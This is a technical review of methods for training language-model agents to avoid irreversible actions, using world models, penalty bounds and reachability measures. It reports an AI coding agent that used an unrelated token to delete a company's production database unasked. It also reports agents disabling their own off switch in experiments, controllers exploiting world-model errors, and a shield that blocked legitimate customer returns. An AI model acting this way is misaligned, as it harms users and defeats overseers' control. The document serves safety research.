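# Training language-model agents to avoid irreversible actions with learned world models and penalties

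## Agents, world models and penalties: the background

A language-model agent is a language model that chooses actions, such as shell commands, clicks or payments, sees their results and chooses again. Some of these actions are irreversible, meaning that neither the agent nor the people it works for can practically restore the earlier state. Agents have already taken such actions by mistake on live systems. One proposed remedy comes from safe reinforcement learning, which studies how to train a system by reward while keeping it within limits. This remedy uses a world model, a learned model that predicts how an environment will respond to an action. During training, the agent loses reward whenever the world model predicts that an action will lead to a forbidden result, so the agent can learn to avoid the action without carrying it out. Most of the theory behind this was developed for robots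 and other machines that move, and it is not obvious that it applies to actions written in text.

### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model puts the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools into a prompt. The model then generates either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to use one of those tools. If it generates a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message, which may be hundreds of calls later.

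Suppose an agent is asked to free disk space on a server. It might first run a command to check how full each disk is, then another to list the largest folders. The output shows some old logs and a large folder with "backup" in its name. The agent deletes the folder, which held the only copy of a customer database, then checks the disk again and reports success.

Bolin notes that such an agent's tool calls can modify the machine, and that a coding agent's main output is often the files it changes rather than its closing message. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox that restricts which files and networks a command can reach, but third-party tools have to enforce their own limits.

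The observation the agent gets back after an action may also reveal little of what happened. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* that deleting a file can change the environment without any informative output. On the server, the command that destroys the database can return the same output as one that removes an empty folder.

### How reinforcement learning trains it

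Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using a number as feedback. The state is the complete condition of the server at one moment, including every file and running program; the agent sees only part of it. An action is one command. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself, and training adjusts its weights. The reward is the number that the agent receives after an action, for example 1 when the disk first falls below 80 per cent full and 0 otherwise.

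Later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets by how much. If r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ the reward for the one after it, and so on, the discounted total is the return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The value of a state is the average return a policy collects from that state onward. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9. A careful route might need three commands: find the old logs, check that no program is using them, and delete them. Its reward comes at the third command, so its return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. Deleting the backup folder takes only one command, so its return is 1, which makes it the better choice by reward alone.

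Wolfe's explainer *Agentic World Models* divides the training of language models into two alternating steps. First, the current model attempts a set of tasks, producing sequences of actions and results called rollouts. Then an update to the weights makes the actions in the better rollouts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common method, compares each rollout's reward with the average for all attempts at the same task. Most agents receive a single reward per rollout, based on whether it succeeded. If two of four attempts free the disk space, one by removing logs and the other by deleting the backup, both earn 1 against an average of 0.5, so the update reinforces both.

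A designer can give the deletion a bad reward, but an agent ordinarily learns from a bad reward by receiving it, probably many times, because a single example changes a large model very little. When the error is permanent, each repetition causes a real loss.

A simple solution for many tasks is to train on disposable copies of a machine and reset them after every attempt. This works well for a terminal but much less well for a bank account or a live mailbox, since there may be no faithful copy to reset. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, gives the example of an agent training on a live user account, where it could move financial assets or take irreversible actions on the internet.

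### World models as a substitute for the environment

The idea of practising on a learned model is more than thirty years old. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) presented Dyna, a family of designs in which learning alternates between the world and a learned model of it. In a navigation task, one Dyna system simultaneously learned by trial and error, built its world model and used that model to plan routes. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (Sutton, 1991) describes a version of Dyna that allows for world models that are probabilistic and often incorrect.

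*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) went further and trained the agent without the real environment. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it was the first paper to make this work at scale from raw pixels, and it revived a design that Schmidhuber had published in 1990. One test used a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would be dead in it. They then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely on these predictions. In the real game, the best controller survived for an average of 1,092 time steps, above the 750 required to solve the task.

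This work is a forerunner of the safety proposal because the controller learned to avoid a fatal event by encountering only predictions of it. The world model, however, learned about death from actual random play, in which a fireball ends the game after about 210 of a possible 2,100 steps. Dying in a game does no harm, but a world model of a server has to learn about equivalent events from logs of past accidents, from disposable copies of the server, or from what a language model has picked up by reading.

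The same experiments showed that a controller can learn to exploit a world model's errors, including its failure to predict dangers. Ha and Schmidhuber varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's predictions are. At the lowest temperature they tried, the monsters in the predicted game stopped shooting, and the controller scored 2,086 there but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play. In other runs, the controller discovered movements that made fireballs vanish as they formed, which worked only in the predicted game.

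With language models, the world model can read and write text. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained two such models on more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web browsers and Android phones. Each model receives a description of the environment, the history so far and the agent's new action, then generates the next observation. One prompt, similar to the disk example, describes a machine with 2 GB of free space on which a large software package should download normally but fail to unpack, after which the disk report should show a full disk.

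The Qwen Team lists irreversible operations among the reasons for simulating, alongside proprietary systems and systems with no public version, but its experiments tested competence. Training in some 4,000 simulated environments raised an agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark of everyday computer work and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With a general-purpose language model as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, so most of the improvement depended on the quality of the world model. Neither comparison measured how much damage the agent did.

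Such a simulator must also keep track of how earlier actions changed the environment. If the agent deletes a file, an attempt to read it twenty steps later should fail, even though the deletion produced no visible output. Long and colleagues therefore gave their world model an explicit record of the current state, which it updates after each action, and a reference on the environment's behaviour compiled from old interaction logs. For irreversible actions, tracking the state probably matters more than reproducing the exact wording of the output, because the harm is a change to the state.

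A language-model agent can serve as its own text-based world model. Wolfe describes methods in which the agent learns to predict the output of its commands while it learns to act, using the same weights for both. This may make the agent better at predicting consequences, but it does not by itself give the agent an incentive to avoid any of them.

### Yang's case for an intermediary

Yang makes the general argument for putting a world model between agents and the real world. Agents would do most of their training and testing in the world model and act in the real world only occasionally, to gather data and check results. The data would improve both the world model and the agent. A world model in Yang's sense has three parts: one predicts what happens next, one predicts rewards, and one generates realistic tasks.

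The argument works largely by ruling out alternatives. Imitating human experts produces agents that cope badly with unfamiliar situations, and expert demonstrations are expensive. Learning from a fixed log of past behaviour is unstable and usually tied to one task. Hand-written simulators differ from the systems they imitate. The remaining option, practising on the real system, is slow and sometimes dangerous, and it also has a statistical problem. By the time a delayed reward arrives, the policy has changed since it chose the actions that earned it. The usual correction multiplies each update by the ratio of the new policy's probability for an action to the old one's, but this ratio can become very large or shrink towards zero as updates accumulate. Yang adds that expensive actions tend to be rare and to have large effects on the update, so learning is least stable for the most consequential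 decisions.

This position paper discusses speed more than safety. It gives a good reason for agents to make their mistakes in simulation, but doing so would not necessarily teach them to stop making those mistakes. An agent that is rewarded in simulation after deleting a backup has learned to delete backups. Yang also accepts that a simulated back end, such as a payment system, only approximates the live one, so an agent may still struggle when it moves to the real system.

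### Violations, costs and penalties

The simulation therefore needs a signal for harm. A constraint violation is a state or an action that the designer has ruled out, for instance the deletion of the only copy of a database. A cost is a number, kept apart from the reward, that records violations: 1 for a step that commits one and 0 for any other. (Yang uses the same word for the time and computation that an action consumes.) A penalty is an amount that training subtracts from the reward when a violation occurs or when the world model predicts one. The number of steps ahead that the prediction covers is the horizon, H. Let ĉ be 1 if the world model predicts a violation within H steps and 0 if it does not, and let λ be the size of the penalty. The agent then trains on the reward

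r′ = r − λĉ

The proposal has four steps:

1. The agent puts forward a candidate action, and the world model predicts its result and the few steps after it.
2. A checker compares the predicted states with the constraints.
3. If it finds a violation, the training software subtracts the penalty from the reward.
4. The update to the policy makes that action less likely in similar situations.

In the disk example, a penalty of 0.1 lowers the return from deleting the backup to 0.9, which is still higher than the 0.81 from the careful route. A penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 0.5, which makes the careful route better. A theorem gives a penalty size that is sufficient under certain assumptions. All of this assumes that the flagged action never runs for real during training, so either the whole rollout happens inside the world model or the software withholds the action from the live system.

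Language models can learn from predicted outcomes, at least in tasks other than avoiding irreversible actions. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose changes to the way other language models are built. A second model predicted how much each proposal would help, and those predictions supplied the main part of the reward. The trained model's proposals produced larger real gains than those of a stronger model without this training. But when the predictor relied only on a fixed set of 100 past experiments, its accuracy at ranking pairs of proposals fell from 0.72 to 0.37 during training, which is worse than chance, because the trained model had drifted towards proposals that the predictor overrated. Lin and colleagues kept accuracy at 0.61 or higher by periodically running the top-rated proposals and updating the predictor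 with the real results. This fix is awkward for irreversible actions, because it would mean carrying out actions that the world model rates as safe to find out whether they are.

A shield can also use the same prediction at run time. It checks each proposed action and blocks or replaces any that look unsafe. A shield doesn't change the policy, but it needs the world model at every step for as long as the agent is in use. A penalty changes the policy during training, so the agent can run without the world model afterwards. However, a penalty only makes the penalized actions less likely. An agent that has learned to avoid deleting backups may still occasionally delete them, and without a shield nothing would block the deletion. A designer can combine a penalty with a shield.

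Several questions remain for experiments to answer. Someone has to define what counts as a violation, even though the same command can be harmless in one folder and destructive in another. The violation has to occur within the horizon, but a missing backup may go unnoticed until someone needs it. The world model has to predict accidents accurately, although they are rare in most records of ordinary work. The penalty has to outweigh the reward for finishing the task without making the agent leave the disk full because every deletion looks risky. It is also unclear whether a method that keeps a robot from hitting a wall, where the danger depends on distance and speed, will work on a server, where the danger can depend on whether another copy of a file exists.

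## What makes an action irreversible

A penalty needs a rule for which predicted results count as violations, and irreversibility is an obvious candidate. But a user who deletes a file may have no way to get it back, while a colleague with access to the backups can restore it in a minute. So a usable definition has to specify which earlier state must be reachable, who must be able to reach it, and how much effort, money and time that may take.

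### A definition

An action is irreversible for a given group and deadline if the group cannot, before the deadline, return the system to a state it accepts as equivalent to the one just before the action. It is also irreversible if even the easiest way to do so would take more money, work and lost service, combined, than the group would reasonably accept. For an agent, the relevant group is the agent itself and the people it works for.

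*Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly defines an action as irreversible if nothing can compensate for it or if compensating for it takes too many resources. It also distinguishes the agent's context from the outside world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can only sometimes reverse the agent's effects on the world. For example, rewinding an agent to before it made a payment does not return the money.

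According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone recorded it in full, the person responsible can write it back without help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed state.

Their experiments also show that going back to s can be the wrong aim. In one, an agent edited a file and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test, but a merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved it. People usually want the state the system would now be in if the agent had not acted, which equals s only if nothing else has changed. An undo command may also restore less than it seems to. The usual way to undo a commit in Git, a program that tracks versions of code, restored the files but lost the markers of an unfinished merge.

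### Harm, permission and irrecoverable states

Reversibility and harm are separate properties of an action. If an agent mistakenly charges a customer's card 5,000 dollars, a refund returns the money, but the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. Sending an email to confirm a meeting is irreversible but harmless.

Whether an action is reversible does not depend on whether it is authorised. Closing an account for good is irreversible even when the customer has asked the agent to do it, and an agent may be able to reverse a change to a setting that it had no permission to touch.

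An irrecoverable state is one in which no violation has happened yet but every course of action leads to one. A car moving too fast to stop before a wall is in such a state. Deleting the spare copy of a database is irreversible, but it does not put the server in an irrecoverable state, because the database may keep working for years. Starting a deletion job that nobody can cancel does, even before any files are deleted. Whether a state is irrecoverable depends on what the designer has forbidden, while irreversibility depends only on whether the earlier state can be restored.

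### Test cases

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, R0 to R4. R0 actions change nothing outside the agent. After an R1 action, the agent or its user can restore the earlier state. After an R2 action, a known further step can reach an acceptable equivalent of that state with limited effort. Recovering from an R3 action takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. Nobody can recall or compensate for the effects of an R4 action.

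| Action | Who can restore the earlier state | Limits | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment to a seller that gives refunds | The buyer, through the seller's refund process | Fees and the refund deadline | R2 |
| Bank transfer to the wrong person | The recipient or a bank, if they cooperate | Unknown cost and delay | R3 |
| Deletion of a private file with a backup | The agent or the user | The backup's age and expiry date | R1 |
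| Deletion of a file without a backup | Usually nobody | None that anyone can rely on | R4 |
| Email to an outside recipient | Nobody | A recall cannot make the recipient forget it | R4 |
| Publication of personal data | Nobody | Removal stops only new readers | R4 |
| Script with unknown effects | Unknown | Unknown until someone reads or runs it | R4 by default |

Refunding a card payment returns the buyer's money, but if the payment was for the last seat on a flight, cancelling it may lose the seat. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not take the existence of a refund operation as proof that all the consequences are limited.

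Class R4 includes any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the stored message. A penalty based on class alone would therefore treat a harmless email and a leaked customer list alike.

Scripts are the hardest case for a checker that sees only the command. A command that runs "cleanup.sh" doesn't show what the script deletes. Even a database query that begins with SELECT, the keyword for reading data, can call a function that changes data. A world model might do better if it can read the script and predict its effects, but until it does, the cautious choice is to assume the command is irreversible.

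Most agent software has little support for undoing actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found some kind of rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Some of those 27 only correct the agent's own stored facts, so mechanisms that reverse a payment or a deletion are even rarer.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* reproduces founder Jer Crane's account of what followed. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted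 the database. It needed a token, a string that authenticates requests, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, without knowing that it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent a single deletion request, which in nine seconds removed the production database and the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.

When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent called its action "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". That description seemed right for more than 30 hours. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that rental companies lost reservations and that some could not find records for customers who had come to collect their cars.

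Railway then recovered the data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, states that the customer is back online with all of it. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes. That time is counted from Cooper's contact with Crane, well after the deletion. Crane's agreement that the data came back is good evidence because he had publicly blamed Railway.

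Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up any backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion request made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, so neither Crane nor the agent could tell that recovery was possible. C was infinite for the agent, but for PocketOS it was a day or more of disruption plus help from an outside company, so the deletion was R3 rather than R4.

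Whether a deletion could be undone also depended on how it was made. A customer who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. A world model trained on logs from before that change would still predict that an API deletion causes immediate loss.

Other Railway customers' cases show that whether data can be recovered depends on details that the command does not reveal. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad had lost a business's records to a command run inside the database and asked for the same recovery as PocketOS. The reply was that Railway could not help, because the volume was intact and Railway's safeguards covered only deletions of the volume itself. In mycal2's *Postgres backup restore creates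 volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, every backup contained an already empty database, but Railway reconstructed the records from the deleted data. Backups also expire after 6 days for daily copies, 27 for weekly ones and 89 for monthly ones, according to Railway's *Backups* page.

A training signal should probably still treat the PocketOS deletion as irreversible. Recovering the data depended on copies that neither the agent nor its user knew about, and an agent that learns to rely on unknown copies will eventually delete something that has none. Since the agent sees only part of the state, a sensible label is the probability that C exceeds K, given what the agent and its user could know at the time.

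### Learning and measuring irreversibility

No designer could list all of these situations in advance, so several reinforcement learning methods learn or calculate how hard it is to return to an earlier state.

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu et al., 2017) trains simulated robots with two policies. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy tries to return everything to its starting position. Before each forward action, the software checks the reset policy's value for that action, Q_reset(s, a). If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this value is the probability that the reset will succeed. When the value is below a threshold, the software blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. The method doesn't penalise actions, although the same value could be used to set a penalty.

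In one task, a robot arm pushed a puck that could end up out of reach. The method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. It learns that a state is dangerous only by entering that state, or a similar one, and needing a manual reset. Eysenbach and colleagues also point out that the method treats all manual resets as equally bad, so a broken wine glass counts the same as a block pushed out of the robot's workspace. An agent on a server could learn an undo policy in the same way, but only on a copy of the server that someone else can restore.

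Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, put the measurement into the reward:

r′ = r − λd(x; b)

Here x is the current state, b is a baseline state for comparison, and d measures how far x departs from b. Their measure uses reachability. R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can certainly get from x to y, 0 if it never can, and somewhere in between if success is uncertain. A discount can also lower it for states that take many steps to reach. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states y in the set of states S:

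d(x; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; y) − R(x; y), 0)

Suppose a server holds two backups that the agent can delete but not recreate. There are four possible states: both present, only the first, only the second, and neither. The agent can reach all four from the baseline, where both are present. After it deletes the first backup, it can no longer reach two of the four, so d = 2/4 = 0.5. After it deletes both, it can no longer reach three, so d = 3/4 = 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives 1 in both cases, so it adds no penalty for deleting the second backup after the first.

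Krakovna and colleagues tested this difference in a grid world where the agent has to push a box out of its way. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, while one pushed to the side can still be moved, although the agent cannot restore the exact starting position. The simpler measure failed to steer the agent away from the corner, but relative reachability produced near-optimal behaviour.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. If b is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to stop other people from changing anything. In a simulated restaurant, agents with this baseline removed a dish of sushi from a conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it. Another option is to set b to the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. With this baseline, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected its reward and then put the vase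 back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step alone, and by simulating what would happen afterwards in each case so that delayed effects count too.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues proposed, replaces the states with a set of n arbitrary goals. If Vᵢ(x) is the highest return available from state x for goal i, the penalty is proportional to the average change:

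d(x; b) = (1/n) Σ |Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(x)|

A penalty on changes in either direction applies to gains in ability as well as losses. This made a difference when Krakovna and colleagues gave agents the option of disabling their own off switch, measuring changes against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing since the start. Agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for both left it alone. However, penalising every change can also discourage useful ones.

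Reversibility can also be estimated from records of past behaviour. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Grinsztajn and colleagues that learns the probability that one event precedes another. If whole vases always come before broken ones in the records, breaking is probably irreversible. An agent can then lose reward for steps that appear irreversible. This evidence is imperfect because habit can also produce a fixed order. An office may always print a report before archiving it, even though it could print the report again afterwards.

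All these measurements need reliable information about which states can follow which. Krakovna and colleagues calculated reachability between every pair of states and used a perfect simulator to predict the results of inaction, which is feasible in a small grid but not on a real server. A language model might write a simplified model of the situation, but *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) found that such a model can run and still have the wrong structure. Five language models produced 135 formal models of simple games, of which 134 ran correctly but only 28 exactly matched the structure of the reference. Some of the mismatches may be acceptable differences in detail, but others could add a way back that does not exist, which would make the penalty too low.

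### When the irreversible action is the task

The main objection to penalising irreversibility is that many tasks require irreversible actions. A shopping agent, for example, has to complete the purchase. Krakovna and colleagues contrast breaking eggs, which an agent must do to make an omelette, with breaking a vase only because it is in the way.

The disk example has the same difficulty. The careful route deletes old logs and the quick route deletes the backup folder, and both deletions are permanent. If the penalty for permanently deleting files is p, whatever the files contain, the quick route returns 1 − p. The careful route receives its reward and penalty at the third command, so it returns 0.81(1 − p). No value of p makes the careful route the best choice. If p is below 1, the quick route is better. If p is above 1, both returns are negative and the agent does best by leaving the disk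 full.

Kang and colleagues tested a system that blocks a change unless it can find a good enough way to undo it, using a hand-written table of which operations reverse which. In simulated customer-service tasks with six language models and three industries, average task reward rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. In retail, the score of gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger agents, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The system had blocked 150 of the agent's attempts to return delivered goods and 103 to exchange them, and customers may well have wanted many of these transactions.

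Four of the six agents gained between 0.11 and 0.18 in task reward on airline tasks. But in a separate test with one of them, a version of the system that refused nearly every change gained about as much as the full version (0.087 against 0.080). The benefit may therefore have come from making weak agents do less rather than from judging reversibility well. Task reward also does not measure how much harm the system prevented. The system is a shield, but a penalty based on the same judgement would discourage the same transactions.

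One reply is to compare the action with a baseline, such as inaction, and let the task reward outweigh the penalty when the action is worth its side effects. The penalty for breaking the vase has to exceed the small gain from a shorter path, while the penalty for breaking the eggs has to stay below the value of the omelette. The designer must then specify the baseline, the size of the penalty and how much each lost possibility matters. In the disk example, inaction preserves both the logs and the backup, so a baseline alone does not distinguish losing one from losing the other. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by importance, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. Inaction can also be hard to define. If the agent is driving a car along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, and almost any other damage looks acceptable by comparison.

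Another reply is to make the predicted cost ĉ count only irreversible results that nobody has authorised. If the user permits deleting old logs but not backups, only the quick route incurs the penalty, and any λ above 0.19 makes the careful route better. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes a similar rule for deployed agents. A designer classes each action as fully, partly or not at all compensable, and actions in the last class need explicit authorisation.

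This reply requires a record of what the user has authorised. Technical access is a poor substitute for that record. The PocketOS agent held a token that permitted the deletion, but nobody had asked it to delete anything. Mistakes are harder to specify than missing permission. A user who writes "delete the old backup folder" has authorised a deletion, but probably not of the only copy of a customer database that happens to be in that folder. A checker can recognise this mistake only if it knows what the folder contains and what the user believes it contains.

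The agent can also ask a person to confirm an action before taking it. The designer must decide which actions require confirmation, who can give it and what that person needs to know. Crane argued after the incident that an agent must not be able to complete the confirmation itself. Frequent requests are a burden, however. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recorded runs of an agent, requiring approval for every action in R2 or above. The rules would have paused the harmful action in all 29 runs where an attacker had manipulated the agent and that action was identifiable. They would also have generated 1,904 requests in 1,209 ordinary runs, and only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that succeeded would have finished without a request. Because the runs were recordings, the experiment could not show whether people would read the requests or approve them by habit.

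During training, a simulated user has to answer such questions, and each question should slightly reduce the agent's reward. Otherwise the agent can avoid every penalty by asking before every command, and gains nothing from learning which deletions are safe.

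## How a penalty can make safe actions the best choice

After deciding which results to forbid, a designer must choose how large the penalty should be. In the disk example, deleting the backup was still the best choice with a penalty of 0.1 but not with a penalty of 0.5. Working that out required knowing the reward for both routes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021) derived a penalty size that works without this knowledge. It depends only on the range of possible rewards, the discount factor and an upper limit on how long a violation can take to occur. They also built an algorithm based on this result and tested it on simulated robots.

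### Violations and the states that lead to them

Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car approaching a pedestrian. The driver can accelerate, brake or do neither. Hitting the pedestrian is a violation, one of a set of states the designer lists in advance. A car that is still some metres away but moving too fast to stop is in an irrecoverable state. They call a state unsafe if it is a violation or irrecoverable, and safe otherwise. An action is safe if it leads to a safe state.

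The designer does not have to list the irrecoverable states. That would require knowing how the car moves, including its braking distance at every speed, and the agent is supposed to learn this. The penalty applies only to the collision, so it has to affect the agent's choices earlier, while braking can still prevent the crash.

This works only if collisions follow soon enough. Thomas and colleagues assume that every sequence of actions from any irrecoverable state reaches a violation within a fixed number of steps, H*. For the car, H* is at most the time it takes to brake to a halt, because a braking car that has hit nothing by then has stopped. The environment determines H*, while the designer chooses the horizon H, which is how far ahead to predict.

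An agent with a payment tool can get into the same position as the speeding car. Suppose overdrawing an account is a violation. The agent commits the account to a payment that nobody can cancel and that will exceed any balance available on the due date. The account is still in credit, but an overdraft is now certain. H* must be at least the number of steps the agent can take before the due date.

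### The size of the penalty

Thomas and colleagues change the problem so that an agent that enters a violation state stays there forever and receives a reward of −C at every step, whatever it does. (C here is the size of a penalty, not the cost of restoring an earlier state.) All other states keep their ordinary rewards and behaviour. This trap is a device for calculating values. It treats every violation as permanent, which fits the loss of an only copy better than a refundable payment.

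Let r_min and r_max be the lowest and highest rewards that the agent can receive in one step. The derivation compares the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst result that an agent need accept after a safe one. At best, an agent that has taken an unsafe action collects r_max for H* steps before it falls into the trap. Its return is then

[r_max(1 − γ^H*) − Cγ^H*] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can avoid violations for ever. Even if every step pays the minimum, its return is

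r_min / (1 − γ)

The safe action is better if the unsafe return is lower than this. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and solving for C gives the condition

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

When C satisfies this condition, every safe action has a higher value than every unsafe action in the same state. A policy that maximises the return in the changed problem will therefore always take a safe action if there is one.

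With rewards between 0 and 1, the condition becomes C > 1/γ^H* − 1:

| Steps before the violation (H*) | Minimum C when γ = 0.99 | Minimum C when γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 151 | 0.65 |

A penalty of 0.11 can outweigh rewards of up to 1 because it applies at every step, forever, once the agent is in a trap. With γ = 0.99, ten steps of full reward are worth about 9.6, while the penalties from a trap that begins after them total about 9.9.

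The proof has a small counting error. The assumption measures H* from the irrecoverable state, but the action that leads there comes one step earlier and can also earn a reward. Replacing H* with H* + 1 corrects the error and raises the minimum C for ten steps from 0.11 to 0.12.

In the disk example, γ is 0.9 and deleting the backup leads straight to a violation, so the trap is one step from the action. The condition is therefore C > 1/0.9 − 1, or about 0.11. The agent earns 1 for freeing the space and then loses 0.9C + 0.81C + …, which adds up to 9C. If C is 0.12, deleting the backup returns −0.08, while the careful route still returns 0.81. Any C above about 0.02 is enough in this example, but the condition is stricter because it also has to work when the safe route earns nothing.

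Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, give a separate proof that a finite penalty is enough. They apply the penalty once, on failure, and assume a deterministic environment and an upper limit on the time to failure. Above a certain threshold, the best policy for the penalised problem is also the best safe policy for the original task. Raising the penalty further does not change this, so in theory a designer who is unsure of the threshold can choose a larger penalty.

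They also show that the threshold depends on how the designer rewards the task. In one example, a satellite must hold its orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the reward was 1 at the stable orbit and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough. When the satellite instead received 1 for being near the right altitude at any speed, it could collect reward even when it could no longer avoid a crash, and the penalty had to be about 111. Similarly, a server agent rewarded as soon as disk usage falls below 80 per cent can collect the reward by deleting the backup. If the reward arrives only after a check that the database can still be restored, deleting the backup brings no reward and a much smaller penalty is enough.

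### Harm that arrives late

The required penalty grows exponentially with H*, because each extra step of delay multiplies the trap's effect on the return by γ, so C must rise to compensate. At 500 steps and γ = 0.99, a C of 151 makes the trap worth −15,100. If the predictor wrongly gives a harmless command a 1 per cent chance of leading straight into the trap, the command's value falls by about 151, which is more than the highest return available without a violation, 100. A slightly inaccurate predictor could therefore stop the agent from doing anything.

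Large penalties also make training harder. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on another method for constrained reinforcement learning, they can increase the variance of policy updates and make the policy overly conservative. The theoretical result that a larger penalty does no harm applies to the optimal policy and does not cover how hard that policy is to reach through training.

A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the penalty needed, as the table shows. But the discount factor also determines how the agent weighs quick results against slow ones in its ordinary work, so changing it changes the task. The agent also still has to predict the violation 500 steps ahead.

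When one failure leads to another, it is usually better to penalise the first, as Massiani and colleagues recommend. For example, losing a backup may cause no visible trouble until a restoration fails months later. If the designer defines the violation as the failed restoration, H* is very large. Defining it as the state in which no usable copy exists makes the violation occur as soon as the deletion finishes.

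*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to robots that can get stuck, for example by pushing an object off a table. From the moment a robot enters a state it cannot reverse, it receives a reward slightly below the lowest reward in the task. This is the condition of Thomas and colleagues with H* set to 0, where C only has to exceed −r_min. C does not have to grow exponentially because the penalty starts without delay.

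In exchange, someone has to identify when the robot entered such a state, since the robot may not detect it. Xie and colleagues reduce this work with a binary search. Once a state is irreversible, all later states are too, so a person can check the middle of a recording and rule out half of it. A recording of 10,000 steps needs about 14 checks. On difficult manipulation tasks, the robots needed around 100 human interventions in 3 million steps of training. The same search would work on a series of server snapshots if the person checking them can tell whether a lost file still exists elsewhere. However, Xie and colleagues assume that the best policy never needs to enter an irreversible state, and this assumption is false for an agent whose job is to buy things.

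A violation that happens after a training rollout ends has no effect on training, whatever the value of C. An agent may finish its work on a server within minutes of a deletion, and if the rollout stops there, the agent never reaches the trap.

### When the outcome depends on chance

The result so far assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same effect. Thomas and colleagues sketch, but did not test, an extension to environments with random outcomes. The designer picks a risk level p. An action is p-irrecoverable if the chance of an eventual violation is at least p even when the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Otherwise the action is p-safe. The assumption about H* becomes that, after a p-irrecoverable action, the chance of a violation within H steps is at least q whatever the agent does.

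A penalty now lowers the value of both kinds of action, because a p-safe action can also end in the trap. Raising C by 1 can lower the value of a p-safe action by almost p/(1 − γ), if the violation comes immediately. It may lower the value of a p-irrecoverable action by as little as qγ^H/(1 − γ), because the violation may come only after H steps. A larger penalty is therefore certain to favour the safer action only if qγ^H is greater than p. In that case C has to satisfy

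C > [r_max(1 − qγ^H) − (1 − p)r_min] / (qγ^H − p)

along with a similar condition that matters when the penalty is small.

Suppose p is 0.01, q is 0.5, γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. C must exceed about 1.2 if H is 10, and about 4.7 if H is 100. If H is 390 or more, qγ^H is less than p and no penalty satisfies the condition. A long delay can therefore remove the guarantee when outcomes depend on chance, whereas without chance outcomes it makes the required penalty very large.

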